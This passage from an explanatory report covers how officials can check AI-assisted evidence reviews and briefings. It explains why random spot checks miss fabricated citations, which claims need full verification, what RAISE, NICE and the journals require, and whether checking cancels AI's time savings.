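AI saved 33 hours of analysis and writing, but selection and revision took nearly 13 hours longer. The researcher without AI had engaged with the papers while searching and so chose between them faster. The government departments that commissioned the work also thought that researcher's first draft was stronger. AI therefore seems to have only postponed some of the reading.

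Egan and colleagues judged the finished reviews similar in quality, though one included 20 studies, the other 22, and only four appeared in both. They call this a case study and warn against generalising from it. With one person on each side, different working habits could explain much of the gap. The tools also date from early 2024. Avis and colleagues (2026) tested AI chat programs, research assistants and systematic review tools across 19 rapid evidence products for development and diplomacy. They found the tools promising, particularly in the early stages of research, but limited on complex questions.

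### Why spot checks fail

A department that can't check every reference may decide to check a few at random. South Africa's draft AI policy had 67 academic citations, of which at least six were fabricated. Suppose an official had picked ten. The chance that the first was sound is 61 in 67. If it was, the chance that the second was also sound is 60 in 66, and so on:

chance of missing all six = (61 ÷ 67) × (60 ÷ 66) × … × (52 ÷ 58) ≈ 0.36

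The official would have approved the list about 36% of the time, even though nearly one citation in eleven was fabricated.

A random check is less likely to find an error in a longer list with fewer errors. The White House report on children's health had 522 footnotes, at least seven of them faulty. A random check of 20 would have missed all seven about 76% of the time. That figure assumes the official read each source closely, because three of the seven misrepresented real papers. A title search could have caught only the four that cited invented papers, and a sample of 20 would have missed all four about 85% of the time.

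The official would need to check 26 of the 67 South African citations, or 181 of the 522 White House footnotes, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad citation. After finding one, the official would still have to check the rest. Sampling therefore saves little time, since a title search is quick.

A random sample is even less suited to verifying a particular claim. If the staffing rule depends on one citation among 67, a sample of ten has an 85% chance of missing it.

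### Which claims need a full check

Claims that the decision depends on need all eight steps, whether or not they have a citation. This includes claims about what a law allows or what a court decided, if the department's power to act depends on them. Direct quotations and statements about named people should go through at least the first checker's steps, because an error in them can harm someone even if it doesn't change the decision.

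For the remaining references, it makes sense to search for every title, by hand or with software, and then read a random sample to see whether the sources support the text. Sampling is suitable here because the aim is to estimate the overall quality of the list, and no single background citation matters much. But even if all 20 citations sampled from a long list support the text, as many as 14% of the rest could still be faulty (with 95% confidence).

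The response to a bad result should depend on the type of error. Baethge and Jergas found major misrepresentation in 8.0% of citations in medical papers. At that rate, a sample of 20 citations would include at least one about 81% of the time, so one unsupported background citation is normal and calls for a correction. People rarely invent references, so a fabricated one suggests that a model wrote part of the list from memory, and the official should then open every source.

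### What institutions require

Current rules cover disclosure and responsibility in much more detail than how to check a claim. For research reviews, the main guidance is RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence apply it. Review authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour, and they remain responsible for the result.

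Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests judgments, such as by extracting data or summarising the strength of the evidence. They generally don't need to declare AI that only corrects spelling. The declaration covers the tool's name, version and date, its purpose, the reasons for trusting it, its limitations and any financial interest the authors have in it. Where practical, authors should also describe how they verified the output. The statement supplies a template for the declaration, but it has no place to record which claims somebody checked. RAISE is still changing, and the software company Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* summarises a version dated April 2026.

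Companies and assessment groups that send evidence about treatments to England's NICE must declare their use of AI, explain why they chose the method and describe what people contributed. They remain accountable for everything they submit. These rules are in *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, which NICE last reviewed in August 2024. *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE*, a set of slides by Sonabend-Friend (2026), still listed the position as current guidance in February 2026.

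NICE regards AI estimates of how well one treatment works compared with another as riskier because they could be very influential, and it wants submitters to check them against other methods. The protocol applies the same principle to ordinary sentences that a decision depends on.

Governments could require contractors to deliver the list of claims the decision depends on, the passage and page for each, and the register of entities. The department would then do the blind second check itself. This would be more useful than requiring disclosure alone, which was the subject of Newfoundland and Labrador's policy change after the Deloitte affair. Had Deloitte disclosed its use of AI at the outset, officials would have had a reason to look, but they would still have had to find the affected citations in 526 pages.

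Medical journals have similar gaps. *Artificial intelligence-assisted academic writing* (Cheng, Calhoun and Reedy, 2025) reviews guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, the JAMA Network and the World Association of Medical Editors. All three agree that authors should disclose AI use and that an AI system can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Cheng and colleagues advise against relying solely on a language model to generate references, and warn that some risk remains even if authors double-check them. Liu and colleagues point out that the editors' groups make authors responsible for verification without specifying how a busy clinician should do it.

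arXiv may ban authors for a year if they submit unchecked model output, including invented references, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The threat of a ban gives researchers a reason to check their work before they submit it, but it doesn't apply to funding notices. It also targets the errors that are easiest to prove, so a researcher who cites a real surgical study for a claim about medical wards is unlikely to be banned.

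### Does checking cancel the time saved?

If officials have to read the sources anyway, whether a model is worth using depends on how many claims they check and how long the document would have taken without AI.

Suppose the staffing briefing has 60 references. For each of the six claims the decision depends on, the first official spends 45 minutes and the second spends 30, which comes to 7.5 hours. The register takes an hour, searching for every title takes another, and reading a sample of 20 background sources at 15 minutes each takes five. The total is 14.5 hours. These times are assumptions, and difficult references can take much longer. In the *GhostCite* study, 16 people took about a month to check 2,530 references that the team's software had flagged, but the paper doesn't report the total hours worked.

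In Egan and colleagues' exercise, AI saved 27 hours. If the staffing briefing were part of a project of that size, the checks would use up just over half of that saving. Fully checking all 60 references would take 75 hours, nearly three times what AI saved. The objection therefore applies to checking everything but not, at least on a large project, to checking only the claims the decision depends on.

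It is harder to answer for a short document. If a briefing would take two days to write by hand and AI cuts that by the same 23%, the saving is less than four hours, and the checks take far longer. A human draft needs checking too, since people also misrepresent their sources. But an official who wrote the briefing from the original papers has already opened them, found the passages and noticed which patients the studies covered, while someone checking a model's draft still has to do all of that.

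When a short briefing informs a large spending decision, then, a model may save no time on the claims the decision depends on. The official might do better to write those sentences from the sources and use the model for the rest. Skipping the checks would appear to save time, but in the staffing example it would have committed the department to spending $60 million a year based on a result from the wrong wards.
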